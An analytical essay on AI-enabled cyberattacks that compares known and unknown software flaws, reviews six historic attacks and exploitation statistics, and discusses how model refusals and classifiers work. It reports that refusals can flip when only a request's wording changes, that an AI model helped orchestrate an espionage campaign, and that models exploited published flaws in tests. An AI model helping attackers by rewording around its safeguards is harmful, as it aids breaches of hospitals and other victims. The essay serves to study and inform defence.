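# Known exploits or new vulnerabilities: where the risk of AI-enabled cyberattacks lies and what refusals can catch

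## Known flaws, new flaws and the two positions

Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT, can read and write code well enough to help someone carry out a cyberattack. The same answers often help defenders. To limit misuse, developers train their models to refuse some security requests, and several also run separate automatic filters that block whatever looks harmful.

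People disagree about what those refusals should focus on. One view is that most serious damage comes from malicious software and software flaws that are already public, so a dangerous request can usually be recognized by its wording. Another is that the gravest danger is AI that finds previously unknown flaws and builds new attacks from them, in response to requests that read like ordinary security research. Both views use the words "known" and "new", which cover more than one distinction. Following a single flaw from beginning to end helps separate these distinctions.

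### The life of a flaw

A vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in software that lets someone make it do something its owner did not allow. The official definition, in the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024), also includes insecure default settings. It excludes malware, which is software written to do harm, such as a virus, though malware may use a flaw to get into a system.

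Take an invented case. In 2021 a programmer at a company that sells file-transfer servers writes a routine that trusts whatever length a visitor's computer declares for a file name. Customers install the product and for four years nobody notices. In January 2025 an outside researcher sends the server a malformed name and it crashes. Her input is a proof of concept: it triggers the vulnerability without yet giving her control of the machine. An exploit would do that. It is working code, or a set of steps, that uses a vulnerability to gain access or control. The crash still counts for a lot, because it proves that she has located the mistake and can hit it on demand, which Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, rank among the hardest steps on the way to an exploit. (Usage varies. Some security agencies call any code that would allow an attack a proof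 of concept.)

Her discovery splits the world into people who know about the flaw and people who don't. This description comes from *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure is a Process, Not an Event*, by CERT/CC, a US centre that mediates between people who find flaws and software makers. She tells the company. Researchers commonly give a maker a fixed period, often 90 days, before they publish details, according to *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026). The company confirms the report and reserves a CVE, the public identifier for a disclosed vulnerability, but leaves its record empty for now. In March the company releases a patch, publishes an advisory and fills in the record.

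Until that day the flaw was a zero-day, a vulnerability that is unknown to the software's maker or attacked before a fix exists. If a criminal had found it in 2023, customers would have had no patch to install. From March it is an n-day, a flaw that has been disclosed and patched but is still open on every system whose owner has not installed the patch. The patch gap is the time between when a fix becomes visible and when it is installed on a given system. CERT/CC places the release of a patch in the middle of the process because somebody still has to install it. A hospital that could restart the server only during a maintenance window in the autumn would have a patch gap of half a year.

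The gap can also open before the official release. Mozilla keeps the source code of its Firefox browser public, and the Firefox patches that Xiao and colleagues studied appeared there a median of 19 days before the release that carried them to users. Anyone who compares the old code with the new can see what changed and work out what was wrong.

In April an attacker does this with the file-transfer server and writes an exploit. In May someone else posts a working exploit online. In June a ransomware gang, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment, uses the posted code against the hospital. The flaw now qualifies as a known exploited vulnerability (KEV), one that a catalogue lists as used in real attacks. The best-known catalogue belongs to the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* sets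 three conditions for a listing: a CVE, reliable evidence of exploitation, and a clear remedy. Failed attempts count as exploitation, even against a decoy machine, but scanning for vulnerable systems and publishing a proof of concept do not.

CISA makes that last distinction because publishing an exploit is different from using one in an attack. Mosk, who measures the two separately, calls them "only loosely linked". Many flaws with public exploit code are never attacked, and many attacks use code that nobody publishes.

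### Four cases

"Known or new?" therefore joins two questions. Is the flaw public? And is a working exploit for it public?

| Case | Flaw public? | Working exploit public? | Fix available? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reused exploit | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| New exploit for a patched flaw | Yes | No | Yes |
| Unknown flaw | No | No | No |
| New attack chain from known parts | Yes, each one | Often for the parts, not for the whole | Usually, for each flaw |

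An unknown flaw with a public exploit has no row, because publishing the exploit gives the flaw away.

WannaCry, the worm that encrypted computers around the world in May 2017, reused an existing exploit. Microsoft had patched the flaw 59 days earlier, and the exploit had leaked online the month before. The worm's makers had to build malware around the exploit, but they did not have to discover the flaw or work out how to use it. A flaw can also move between rows. Before Microsoft learned of this one, the exploit attacked an unknown flaw.

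Writing a new exploit for a patched flaw takes more skill, and until recently it took time. After the 2023 patch for Citrix Bleed, a flaw in widely used network equipment, about two weeks passed before a public exploit appeared. Xiao and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested how far AI shortens that wait. They gave several models recent Firefox patches for publicly known flaws, without the original finders' reports. The strongest model, Claude Mythos Preview, turned a number of them into new, working exploits within hours.

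An unknown flaw has no patch to work from, so the searcher has to find the mistake in the code itself. Mosk recounts that Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent for security research, found a previously unknown memory flaw in SQLite, a database engine. Google was looking for flaws to get them fixed, but an attacker who found the same flaw would have had a zero-day.

An attack chain combines several steps or exploits to reach the attacker's goal. The gang in the invented case might enter the hospital through the file-transfer flaw, use a second published flaw to gain administrator rights, and then copy out patient records with the hospital's own backup tools. Each piece is public, but the sequence does not exist until the gang assembles it. The nearest real example with AI is GTG-1002, an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025 as the first orchestrated by an AI. Linder, Segal and colleagues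 (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, cite it as a case in which many requests, each contributing little, added up to a serious attack. They do not say that every part was public, but in both cases someone who looks at one piece at a time cannot see the whole attack.

### How a model comes to refuse

Developers train a model to refuse requests rather than programming each refusal line by line. They usually start with a detailed written policy, as Linder and colleagues describe. They use it to produce example requests, some written by people and some by other models, and train the model to decline the ones the policy forbids. The model then applies this learned tendency to requests the examples didn't cover.

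A second layer of protection, called a classifier, often sits outside the model. It is a smaller model that reads requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as harmful. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the two layers work together in Claude Fable 5, which the company released in June 2026. The model is trained to decline dangerous requests, and classifiers monitor the exchange as it happens. If a classifier intervenes, the user is notified and a less capable model handles the request. Anthropic deliberately sets the classifiers to block some requests that are probably innocent. This "safety margin" lowers the chance of missing a harmful request but annoys legitimate users.

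The boundary can differ between users. OpenAI trained its GPT-6 Astra model to refuse a broader range of requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk, according to OpenAI's safety overview.

A marker is a word or phrase that signals danger by itself, such as the name of a malware family. A refusal depends on markers if adding or removing them changes the decision while the requested action stays the same. For example, Linder and colleagues wrote two requests for identical actions that differed only in their opening lines, and three leading models refused one and complied with the other.

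Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, found that closeness in meaning to harmful material predicts refusals better than the presence of particular terms. Defenders still have trouble, because they have to talk about attacks. An analyst who asks how a piece of malware survives a restart may want to remove it or copy it, and the question reads the same either way. This is a dual-use request, meaning that the answer is useful to both attackers and defenders.

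### The case for concentrating on known flaws

CISA tells organisations to fix the flaws in its catalogue first, because attackers are using them now. Xiao and colleagues write that a large part of real-world harm comes from n-days, and consider them "in some ways" more dangerous than zero-days, since the patch shows attackers where to look. Many of the systems that stay unpatched longest, such as medical devices and industrial controls, are also hard to replace.

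The next claim is that the attackers who gain most from a chatbot are those with little skill, and that they are likely to ask for what they want by name, such as ransomware, a tool to steal passwords or an exploit for a particular CVE. Skilled attackers can disguise a request, but they need the help less. Defenders, for their part, badly want unknown flaws found. In the document that explains Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic endorses the security community's long-held view that finding flaws and disclosing them responsibly helps defenders more than attackers. If so, a developer who refuses the recognisable requests and allows research into unknown flaws would prevent much of the harm while hindering defenders only modestly.

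That position is coherent, but it goes further than any of its sources. CISA's guidance covers the order in which to patch and does not mention AI refusals. Xiao and colleagues want faster patching and safer programming languages, and do not suggest that recognisable wording would stop the attacks they describe. Anthropic does intend to block every request to write, improve or spread ransomware and other malware, because it judges that such help benefits attackers far more than defenders. But it sorts requests by the kind of activity. It lists taking malware apart to study it as a benign use, and its list of things to block also includes exploit development, which security professionals do every day.

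### The case for concentrating on new flaws

Patching, the ordinary defence, does not work against an unknown flaw because no patch exists. Even after someone detects an attack on a zero-day, the flaw stays unpatched for a median of 9 days and a mean of 34, according to research that Mosk cites. Past incidents may also be a poor guide to future losses. Linder and colleagues argue that a small fraction of attacks does a disproportionate share of the damage, and that much of the risk lies with a few highly capable groups. If they are right, the number of attacks that used old flaws is little help in predicting where the worst one will come from.

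The argument then turns to uplift, which is how much more an attacker can do with a model than with the other tools available. Anthropic illustrates it with Log4Shell, a flaw in a very common piece of logging software that became public in December 2021. If somebody had tricked a model into finding Log4Shell before anyone else knew of it, the uplift would have been severe. Every scanner now detects the flaw, so the same answer would add nothing today. By this measure, the worry is that models will help with things that are not yet public, and they have become good at those. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra its "Critical" cybersecurity rating in September 2026. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the rating means the model can, with suitable tools and access, find unknown flaws and develop ways to exploit them across multiple well-protected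 systems without a person directing each step.

Requests of this kind may contain no sign of whether they come from a defender or an attacker. Defenders routinely ask a model to check a private codebase for common security mistakes, and Linder and colleagues point out that the same request could equally be the first step in a break-in.

Here too, none of the sources takes either position in full. Anthropic aims to stop Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find, which fits the uplift argument, yet its researchers wrote the warning about n-days. Linder and colleagues argue that a request does not reliably reveal its author's purpose and would judge it by its technical content, but they do not rank unknown flaws above known ones. Campbell and colleagues object to inferring intent from vocabulary because it hinders defenders, but they take no side on which flaws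 matter most.

Each position ties a claim about harm to a claim about wording, but a new exploit for a patched flaw shows that one claim can hold without the other. The flaw is public and the harm may be large, yet the request may be only a question about what changed between two versions of a program. Someone can accept everything CISA and Xiao and colleagues say about old flaws and still doubt that markers would catch the people who exploit them. One side also counts total damage, while the other counts the damage that a model makes possible, which is all a refusal can affect. If the exploit is already free to download, an attacker whom the model turns away can get it that way.

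## Working out where past damage came from

People on both sides of this dispute usually cite the same few past attacks. Six of them are a fair starting point, though they are famous cases rather than a representative sample.

### Six large attacks

Stuxnet, a worm that came to light in 2010, sabotaged the centrifuges in which Iran enriched uranium. According to *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, 2011), its makers wanted to reprogram industrial controllers and hide the changes from the operators. To reach the controllers, the worm had to cross ordinary Windows computers, and a Kaspersky researcher told eWeek that it did so using four previously unknown flaws and two stolen digital certificates. It also used an older flaw, which Kaspersky's blog Securelist identified as MS08-067. The Conficker worm had already made that flaw notorious, and Microsoft had patched it in 2008.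 A security magazine had also described one of the four "previously unknown" flaws in 2009, but Microsoft had overlooked it. The usual estimate is that Stuxnet wrecked about a thousand centrifuges, but there is no reliable estimate of what that damage cost.

WannaCry is the favourite example of people who worry about old flaws. The patch for the flaw it exploited was 59 days old when it struck. The IT body of Britain's National Health Service (NHS) had sent critical alerts in March and April 2017 telling organisations to patch, according to *Investigation*, the National Audit Office's account of the largest cyberattack to have hit the NHS in England. A law firm's commentary, Penningtons' *the National Audit Office investigation into the Wannacry ransomware attack*, points out that every NHS organisation WannaCry infected had Windows systems that were unpatched or no longer supported. The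 British government later put the cost to the NHS at £92 million. Estimates of the worldwide cost run from hundreds of millions of dollars to about $4 billion.

NotPetya followed in June 2017, 105 days after the same patch. The attackers, whom the US and British governments identified as Russian military intelligence, broke into the company behind a Ukrainian accounting program and sent the malware to its customers as an update. From there it spread with the exploit that WannaCry had used, a second exploit from the same leak, and passwords it collected from the memory of infected machines. A company could patch nearly every computer and still lose its whole network, because one unpatched machine might hold an administrator's password that worked on all the others. The White House estimated the damage at more than $10 billion.

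The SolarWinds attackers, whom the US government identified as Russia's foreign intelligence service, hid malicious code in updates to Orion, a network management program. Up to 18,000 customers installed it during 2020. The attackers then went further into the networks of about a hundred companies and nine US federal agencies. Orion's customers had no flaw to patch, and installing updates promptly exposed them to the attack. The loss was mostly information, which is hard to price.

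In late May 2023 the extortion gang Cl0p began using a previously unknown flaw in MOVEit, a file-transfer product, to copy data from customers' servers. The maker released a patch a few days later, but much of the copying was over by then. The gang took data on over 90 million people from more than 2,700 organisations.

Colonial Pipeline, which carries close to half the fuel used on the US East Coast, shut down for about five days in May 2021 after a ransomware gang got into its office network. The company paid the gang $4.4 million, and petrol stations across the south-east ran out of fuel. The gang used a leaked password to log in to an old remote-access account, without exploiting any software flaw. The account had no second check, such as a code sent to a phone.

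| Attack | Main way in or means of spreading | Flaw's status that day | Exploit first used as | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet | Four unknown flaws, one old one | Mostly unknown | Zero-day | About 1,000 centrifuges |
| WannaCry | Leaked exploit | Patched 59 days earlier | Zero-day | Up to about $4 billion |
| NotPetya | Poisoned update, leaked exploits, stolen passwords | Patched 105 days earlier | Zero-day | Over $10 billion |
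| SolarWinds | Poisoned update | No flaw in the usual sense | None | Secrets of agencies and companies |
| MOVEit | Unknown flaw | Unknown | Zero-day | Data on over 90 million people |
| Colonial Pipeline | Leaked password | No flaw | None | Five-day shutdown, $4.4 million ransom |

### Status on the day, or origin

Of the six attacks, two used flaws that were unknown on the day of the attack, two used flaws that had already been patched, and two used no flaw. The two attacks on patched flaws were WannaCry and NotPetya. The US National Security Agency built the main exploit behind both, and reportedly used it for years before Microsoft learned of the flaw. Counted by the origin of the exploit, then, four attacks used exploits that began as zero-days, two used no exploit, and none used an exploit that somebody worked out from a patch.

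Both counts are legitimate, but they are useful for different decisions. A hospital deciding whether to patch this week needs to know the vulnerability's status on the day of the attack, since a patch would have stopped WannaCry's exploit whoever had built it. For a developer deciding what a model should refuse, the origin matters too, because it shows where help would have made a difference. WannaCry's makers could have used help only with the malware. An agency with its own experts had made the difficult discovery years earlier, and a chatbot's refusal would not have slowed them down.

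Current ransomware statistics have the same ambiguity. VulnCheck (2026), a company that tracks exploitation, reported that 56.4% of the ransomware-linked CVEs of 2025 first came to notice because somebody was already exploiting them as zero-days. This figure counts how the flaws came to notice, not when ransomware gangs began using them, so a flaw that a gang picked up four months later, after the patch, is still included. VulnCheck also found that about a third of the 2025 ransomware-linked CVEs still had no public or commercial exploit in January 2026. Somebody had therefore written exploits for them privately, which suggests that ransomware gangs do not rely only on free downloads.

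None of the six attacks depended on an exploit that the attackers had derived from a patch. Xiao and colleagues at Anthropic found that a model could derive such exploits in hours. These exploits may do little harm, or they may have been rare because they used to take too long, so that an attacker in a hurry waited for a leak. Six cases are too few to tell which explanation is right, and the broader records help only a little.

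### Three sets of records

VulnCheck's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities is much wider than CISA's. It gained 884 flaws in 2025, while CISA's gained 245 (VulnCheck, *State of Exploitation 2026*, 2026). *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) counted 495 for the first half of 2026. Attackers had exploited 23.43% of these on or before the day the CVE was published, down from 28.93% in 2025, but the median time from publication to the first evidence of exploitation also fell, from 120 days to 80.

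So fewer flaws were attacked on or before the day they were published, yet attackers still got faster overall. The breakdown by age in the longer edition, VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), explains why.

| First evidence of exploitation | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| On or before CVE publication | 256 (29%) | 116 (23%) |
| 1 to 31 days after | 80 (9%) | 75 (15%) |
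| 32 to 365 days after | 228 (26%) | 156 (32%) |
| More than a year after | 320 (36%) | 148 (30%) |

(The top row includes two flaws in each period whose CVEs had not appeared at all.)

The share of flaws exploited before publication or within a month after it (the top two rows combined) hardly changed, from 38% in 2025 to 39% in early 2026, though some of that exploitation shifted from before publication to just after it. The median fell because, further down the table, attackers exploited more flaws within a year and fewer after it. Exploitation has become faster in the sense that the old flaws being exploited are somewhat less old, which does not mean that the first few days have become much more dangerous across the catalogue.

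Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) covers a slightly later period, from January 2025 to August 2026. The group recorded 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025 (Markovic, 2026, *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*). The monthly average rose from 10.5 to 18. Zero-days rose less steeply, from 8 a month to 11 (Mascellino, 2026, *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*). Google's analysts attribute most of the increase to attackers quickly turning newly patched flaws into working attacks, rather than to more zero-days. They think AI tools that compare software versions may be part of the reason.

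The monthly averages support the claim that n-days account for most of the increase. Subtracting the zero-days shows that n-days rose from about 2.5 a month to 7, which is 60% of the growth. But zero-days remained the majority, making up roughly three quarters of Google's exploited flaws in 2025 and three fifths in 2026. The zero-day count also jumped to 22 in August, while the average for the other seven months was about nine, barely above the 2025 level. The jump may be a fluke or the start of a trend, and VulnCheck's half-year figures end too early to show which.

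Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigates break-ins for clients. Its report *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) estimates that the mean time to exploit was minus seven days in 2025, meaning that exploitation began on average a week before the patch. The mean was 63 days in 2018 and minus one day in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

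### Why the figures seem to conflict

Minus seven days and plus 80 days are both correct figures, though they can hardly both be the typical wait. Most of the difference comes from how the waits were calculated and recorded.

Mandiant's figure is a mean, which a few extreme values can shift a long way. Suppose attackers exploit five flaws 60 days before the patch, 20 days before, 5 days after, 10 days after and 30 days after. The mean is minus seven days, but the median is plus five, and attackers exploited three of the five flaws only after a patch existed. Czarniak (2026) of Mandiant, in *Demystifying AI Exploits*, takes the minus seven to mean that attackers often exploit flaws a week before a patch exists, which a mean alone cannot establish. The prominence of zero-days in Google's counts makes that claim plausible, but confirming it would require the distribution. Rapid7's *Threat Landscape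 Report 2026* (2026) shows how much a mean and median can differ in the same data. For 2025, the mean time from a flaw's publication to its appearance in CISA's catalogue was 28.5 days, and the median was 5.0.

Mandiant and VulnCheck also start counting at different moments. Mandiant counts from the release of the patch, as Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* explains, whereas VulnCheck counts from the publication of the CVE. The two often fall on the same day. In an older set of flaws that Google Cloud describes, 59% received a patch on the day of disclosure, but the average gap was about nine days and one Windows flaw waited five months. A CVE can also come long after the patch. For example, a small company might fix a flaw in January without requesting a CVE, attackers might exploit it in March on servers that missed the update, and a researcher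 might obtain a CVE for it in May. VulnCheck would then record exploitation two months before publication, while Mandiant would record it two months after the patch. VulnCheck, which itself published the CVEs for 34 of the 495 flaws, warns that exploitation on the day of publication does not always mean a zero-day.

The choice of flaws probably makes the largest difference. VulnCheck includes any flaw for which evidence of exploitation first appeared in the period, however old the flaw, so 148 of its 495 had been public for more than a year. Google's 141 flaws were all both disclosed and exploited within the eight months, according to the news story *Google* (Greig, 2026). That rule excludes older flaws and raises the share of zero-days. Removing the 148 from VulnCheck's count raises the share exploited on or before publication from 23% to 33%, still far below Google's three fifths. A likely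 reason for the remaining gap is that a third of VulnCheck's flaws are in content management systems, the software behind many websites, and especially in small WordPress add-ons that larger companies' analysts seldom track.

Unsupported software makes it even harder to work out where past damage came from. Mandiant's *Analysis of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends* (matthewnichols, 2024) counts zero-days "excluding end-of-life technologies". The exclusion is sensible, since a flaw that nobody will ever patch would otherwise stay a zero-day forever, but it leaves out some of the worst-hit machines. When WannaCry struck, Windows XP had no publicly available patch, and Microsoft released one only the next day.

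These records give different answers depending on which flaws are counted, so quoting only one count could mislead readers. Google counted flaws that became public this year and that attackers have already used, and a majority were zero-days. VulnCheck counted all the flaws that attackers first used this year, including older ones, and found that most had been public for at least a month.

### From counting flaws to measuring harm

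Both sentences are about flaws, but the dispute is about damage. Drawing a conclusion about damage from them requires assuming that flaws of each kind do similar amounts of harm, which is far from true.

The catalogues record the first known exploitation of a flaw but not the number of victims, so a flaw in an obscure WordPress add-on counts as much as the MOVEit flaw. The date of first exploitation also doesn't show when most of the damage happened. The three flaws that Mandiant encountered most often in its 2025 investigations were all first exploited as zero-days, Help Net Security reports. More groups began exploiting at least two of the three after the patch. At least two groups exploited the SharePoint flaw before Microsoft released its fix, and three others did so afterwards. Classifying this flaw as a "zero-day" attributes the victims of all these groups to zero-day attacks, including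 victims who could have patched.

A modest rise in the number of exploited flaws can hide a large rise in their severity. Google counted 127 exploited flaws in all of 2025 and 141 in eight months of 2026. Over the same periods, the number it rated high-risk rose from 28 to 75, according to Markovic. A high-risk rating means that an attack would work reliably, on a wide scale, and without any large obstacle. But the rating measures only potential harm, since even a very dangerous flaw does little damage if few people run the software.

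Counts of flaws also leave out attacks that don't use one. Exploits were the most common way into the networks that Mandiant investigated in 2025, but they accounted for only 32% of the intrusions in which investigators could identify a way in. Voice phishing, where the attacker phones someone and persuades them to grant access, came next with 11%. In another 10%, the attackers used a foothold from an earlier break-in. For ransomware, this was the most common route, at 30%. The Colonial Pipeline attack was therefore not unusual in succeeding without an exploit. These percentages cover clients who hired an expensive firm, so they lean towards larger organisations. Even so, the distinction between known and unknown flaws is relevant to perhaps a third of serious break-ins.

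Linder and colleagues rest much of their case on rare, enormous losses, and an invented example shows why they are right to distrust attack counts. Suppose there are 1,000 attacks in a year, of which 980 use old flaws and 20 use unknown ones. Every attack costs $1 million except one, which uses an unknown flaw and costs $10 billion. Unknown flaws then account for 2% of the attacks and 91% of the damage. If the $10 billion attack had used an old flaw instead, and the number of attacks of each kind had stayed the same, unknown flaws would account for only about 0.2% of the damage. The share of damage from unknown flaws therefore depends almost entirely on which kind of flaw the largest attack used.

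The strength of the effect depends on how quickly large losses become rare. Such losses are commonly modeled with a Pareto distribution, in which the chance of a loss larger than *x* is proportional to *x* to the power of −*α*. If *α* is above 1, the costliest fraction *p* of attacks accounts for *p* to the power (1 − 1/*α*) of all damage. To illustrate, the worst 1% of attacks would cause 10% of the damage if *α* were 2, and 46% if it were 1.2. If the true value is near 1.2, a decade of records can show no very large losses and still be a poor guide to the next decade, because the attack that would dominate the total may not have happened yet.

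This is a good argument against inferring that old flaws cause most harm because most attacks use them. It is a much weaker argument for worrying about unknown flaws in particular, because evidence that skilled attackers do the most damage doesn't show that new flaws do. The most costly attack in the table, NotPetya, exploited flaws that Microsoft had patched more than three months before it struck. Its makers were a highly capable group, which fits Linder and colleagues' view that much of the risk lies with a few such groups, but they didn't need an unknown flaw. Stuxnet's makers had four unknown flaws available and still included an old one.

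NotPetya and WannaCry were so expensive because they spread by themselves. Malware can do this with a stolen password or an old exploit, provided enough machines are vulnerable to it. In the MOVEit attack, by contrast, the servers held valuable data and faced the internet, so the gang could steal from them one after another without the attack spreading from customer to customer.

One version of the argument, about how bad the worst case could be, does single out unknown flaws, however. By May 2017 a great many organisations had installed Microsoft's patch, and WannaCry's exploit did not work on their machines. Had somebody released the same worm in February, it could have infected every Windows computer with the flaw that it could reach, including those of the most careful owners. Patching limits the damage from an old flaw to the extent that people patch, but nothing comparable limits a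 worm that arrives before the patch. No attack on record has combined an unknown flaw, automatic spread and deliberate destruction across the world's networks, so this worst case is an inference. It is a reasonable one, because each ingredient has appeared separately, and the flaw WannaCry used to spread automatically had been unknown only a few months earlier.

For the worst losses, then, I would put more weight on this ceiling argument than on any tally of past attacks.

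### Flaws that nobody has reported

The records' second weakness, which matters most for AI, is that they can include only flaws that somebody has made public. Attackers who find a flaw have good reason to keep it secret.

Garrity's figures on flaws found with AI show the difficulty. He combined a list from the Berkeley Vulnerability Research Initiative with his own list of CVEs credited to Anthropic and counted 1,061 such flaws. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%. The ratio of newly exploited flaws to newly published CVEs in the same half-year was close to that, at 1.4%. Garrity concludes that attackers are no more likely to exploit flaws found with AI than other flaws.

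This comparison is rough. The 1.4% is the number of flaws newly seen under attack, including ones from years ago, divided by the number of CVEs published in those six months. The 1.3% is the exploited share of a fixed group of flaws, many of them probably recent. A closer match would be the share of CVEs that attackers exploited within a month of publication, which was roughly 200 of the some 35,000 published in the half-year, or about 0.6%. By that measure, the AI-found flaws were exploited somewhat more often than average, although the periods of observation still differ. Because 14 is a small number, chance alone could produce it from a true rate anywhere between about 0.7% and 2.2%. The count will also grow if 30% of exploited flaws come under attack only after more than a year.

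Mascellino also reports that half of the flaws Google identified as probably AI-found would let an attacker run code on the machine remotely, compared with 26% of the rest. Google's analysts think this is largely because researchers point their AI agents at critical systems. They also warn that public data undercount AI-found flaws. CVE records have no standard label for them, and cloud companies often fix such flaws on their own servers without requesting a CVE.

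Even if Garrity's conclusion is right, it concerns flaws that defenders found and reported, usually so that the maker could fix them. The fear is about flaws that attackers find with AI and keep secret, which the 1,061 exclude by construction. If investigators later catch an attack that uses one, they will list an exploited zero-day, but they won't know that AI found it unless they also recover the attacker's conversations with a model. We therefore can't estimate the danger of secret flaws from reported ones.

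The same problem is worse for Project Glasswing, which Anthropic set up in April 2026 to let selected organisations use Claude Mythos Preview to secure their software. Anthropic said that the model had produced 23,019 findings. Garrity could trace 126 of them to published CVEs, and attackers had exploited one of those. He takes this as a sign of hype. Outsiders cannot check the unpublished findings, and he fairly complains that Anthropic's public ledger had not grown beyond its original 1,611 entries and that more than 150 had passed the company's own deadline for disclosure.

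But one exploited flaw out of 126 is weak evidence about the other 22,893 findings. Some may be duplicates, trivial, or wrong. Others may be serious flaws kept secret until they are patched, as one would hope. Few attacks on the findings could also mean that defenders used the model well. In any case, the count doesn't show how many of the same flaws an attacker with a similar model could find. It does rule out a prediction that reporting flaws found with AI would set off a wave of attacks on them by the middle of 2026. Attackers did, however, exploit at least one AI-found flaw, in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, within four days of disclosure.

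A better test of the secret-flaw theory is whether zero-day attacks have become more common, since attackers with a growing private stock of flaws should eventually use it. The evidence is mixed. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google found 90 zero-days in 2025, within the previous four years' range of 60 to 100. The share of VulnCheck's flaws exploited by the day of publication fell in early 2026. Both results are evidence against any large effect up to June. Google's 22 zero-days in August suggest an increase, but nobody has yet shown that AI was involved.

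Even this test covers only what investigators catch. Charrier and colleagues count zero-days that were detected and disclosed. They found 14 in edge devices, such as routers and firewalls at the border of a network, but think this probably understates the true number because most of these devices cannot run monitoring software. Spies favour them for the same reason. Kutscher describes intruders who used malware called BRICKSTORM to stay inside networks for almost 400 days. Many organisations keep their logs for only 90 days, so the record of how the intruders got in is gone by the time anybody looks. Some of the same intruders stole what may have been source code and design documents from technology companies, which could help them find more flaws.

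This blind spot is larger for some kinds of attack than others, though. Victims notice ransomware and destructive worms, so the record of shutdowns and wrecked networks is probably close to complete, even if the flaw behind a particular case stays uncertain. The gaps must be largest for stealthy data theft. The past record is therefore more reliable for someone worried mainly about hospitals and pipelines than for someone worried about state secrets.

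Criminals can also wait a long time before using a flaw widely. After the MOVEit thefts, investigators at the consultancy Kroll reviewed old server logs and found signs that Cl0p had been experimenting with the flaw since July 2021. No public list of exploited flaws would have included it during the almost two years before the mass theft.

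## Measuring what AI adds to attacks on known flaws

Working out an exploit from a patch used to be slow, which may be why none of the six attacks above relied on an exploit made that way. Since 2024, researchers have been testing AI models on published flaws to measure how much of that work the models can do, how fast and at what price.

### How a patch gives a flaw away

In the invented file-transfer server, the fix might add a line that checks the declared length of the file name. Anyone who reads the fix can see that the old version lacked this check. Such changes are usually short. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,507 flaws that open-source projects had already fixed, and the median patch changed seven lines in one file. Windows patches take more effort to read, because Microsoft ships compiled programs without their source code and an attacker first has to reconstruct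 readable code.

Finding a flaw is easier than exploiting it. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) describes exploitation as a ladder. The attacker first gets the program to run the faulty code, then makes it misbehave, and then uses the misbehaviour to gain limited control over the program's memory. The attacker must then get past the barriers that the software's makers built to contain such failures, and at the top of the ladder runs code of their own. Few people can complete every step. Google offers $10,000 for the first working exploit of a flaw in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, even if it has already patched the flaw.

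This scarcity protected people who patched late. A hospital six months behind on patches was exposed to every flaw fixed in that time, but nobody had written exploits for most of them. The specialists who could write exploits had limited time and chose the most promising flaws. Even for those, defenders usually had a few weeks to patch. Xiao and colleagues cite a 2020 Mandiant analysis in which 16 of 25 flaws took a month or more to exploit. Many companies still need weeks or months to install a patch, according to Alspach's *Six Months After Mythos, Here’s How AI Is Shaking Up Vulnerability Management* (2026).

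### GPT-4 and fifteen published flaws

In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) gave OpenAI's GPT-4 access to a terminal, a web browser and a search engine, and tested it on 15 published flaws in isolated copies of real software. The agent exploited 13 of the 15 (87%) when given the CVE descriptions, but only one without them. Nine other language models exploited none of the flaws even with the descriptions, and two open-source vulnerability scanners also failed on all 15.

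The 87% success rate includes every flaw the agent exploited in at least one of five attempts. A single attempt worked 40% of the time and cost $3.52 on average, or $8.80 per success. Fang and colleagues estimated that a human expert would need half an hour, at a cost of $25, which shows how modest the targets were. Several were flaws in WordPress add-ons and small web applications. Eleven of the 15 flaws were newer than the model's training data, but the agent could search the web and may sometimes have found someone else's account of the attack.

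Fang and colleagues concluded that finding a flaw is harder than exploiting it. Their result also made the model seem dangerous when given a CVE description and nearly harmless without one, which would favor a refusal policy that looks for CVE numbers. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) repeats the 87% success rate but doesn't mention that the test covered 15 flaws or that the rate fell to 7% without the descriptions.

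The 2024 finding that GPT-4 was better at exploiting flaws than finding them did not hold for harder targets. In early 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 found a batch of flaws in Firefox. Anthropic then asked it to exploit them, and it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, at a total cost of about $4,000. Anthropic concluded that Claude was "much better at finding these bugs than it is at exploiting them". The targets probably explain most of the difference. A known flaw in a small web application may need only a few more steps to become a working attack, whereas a known flaw in a browser engine still leaves most of the steps to be done. Even in the 2024 data, exploitation was part of the difficulty. Without the descriptions, GPT-4 identified the right flaw in a third of the cases but exploited only one.

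### Where the tests start and stop

"Cyber" scores for newer models are easy to misread because the tests cover different stages, from finding a flaw to exploiting it. Developers quote CyberGym, for example, in the safety documentation of the Claude, Kimi and GLM models. In its main task, the model receives the unpatched code and a short description of the flaw, and must produce an input that crashes the unpatched program but not the patched one. Such an input is a proof of concept for a flaw someone else has already found, so a high score doesn't show that a model can discover flaws or exploit them.

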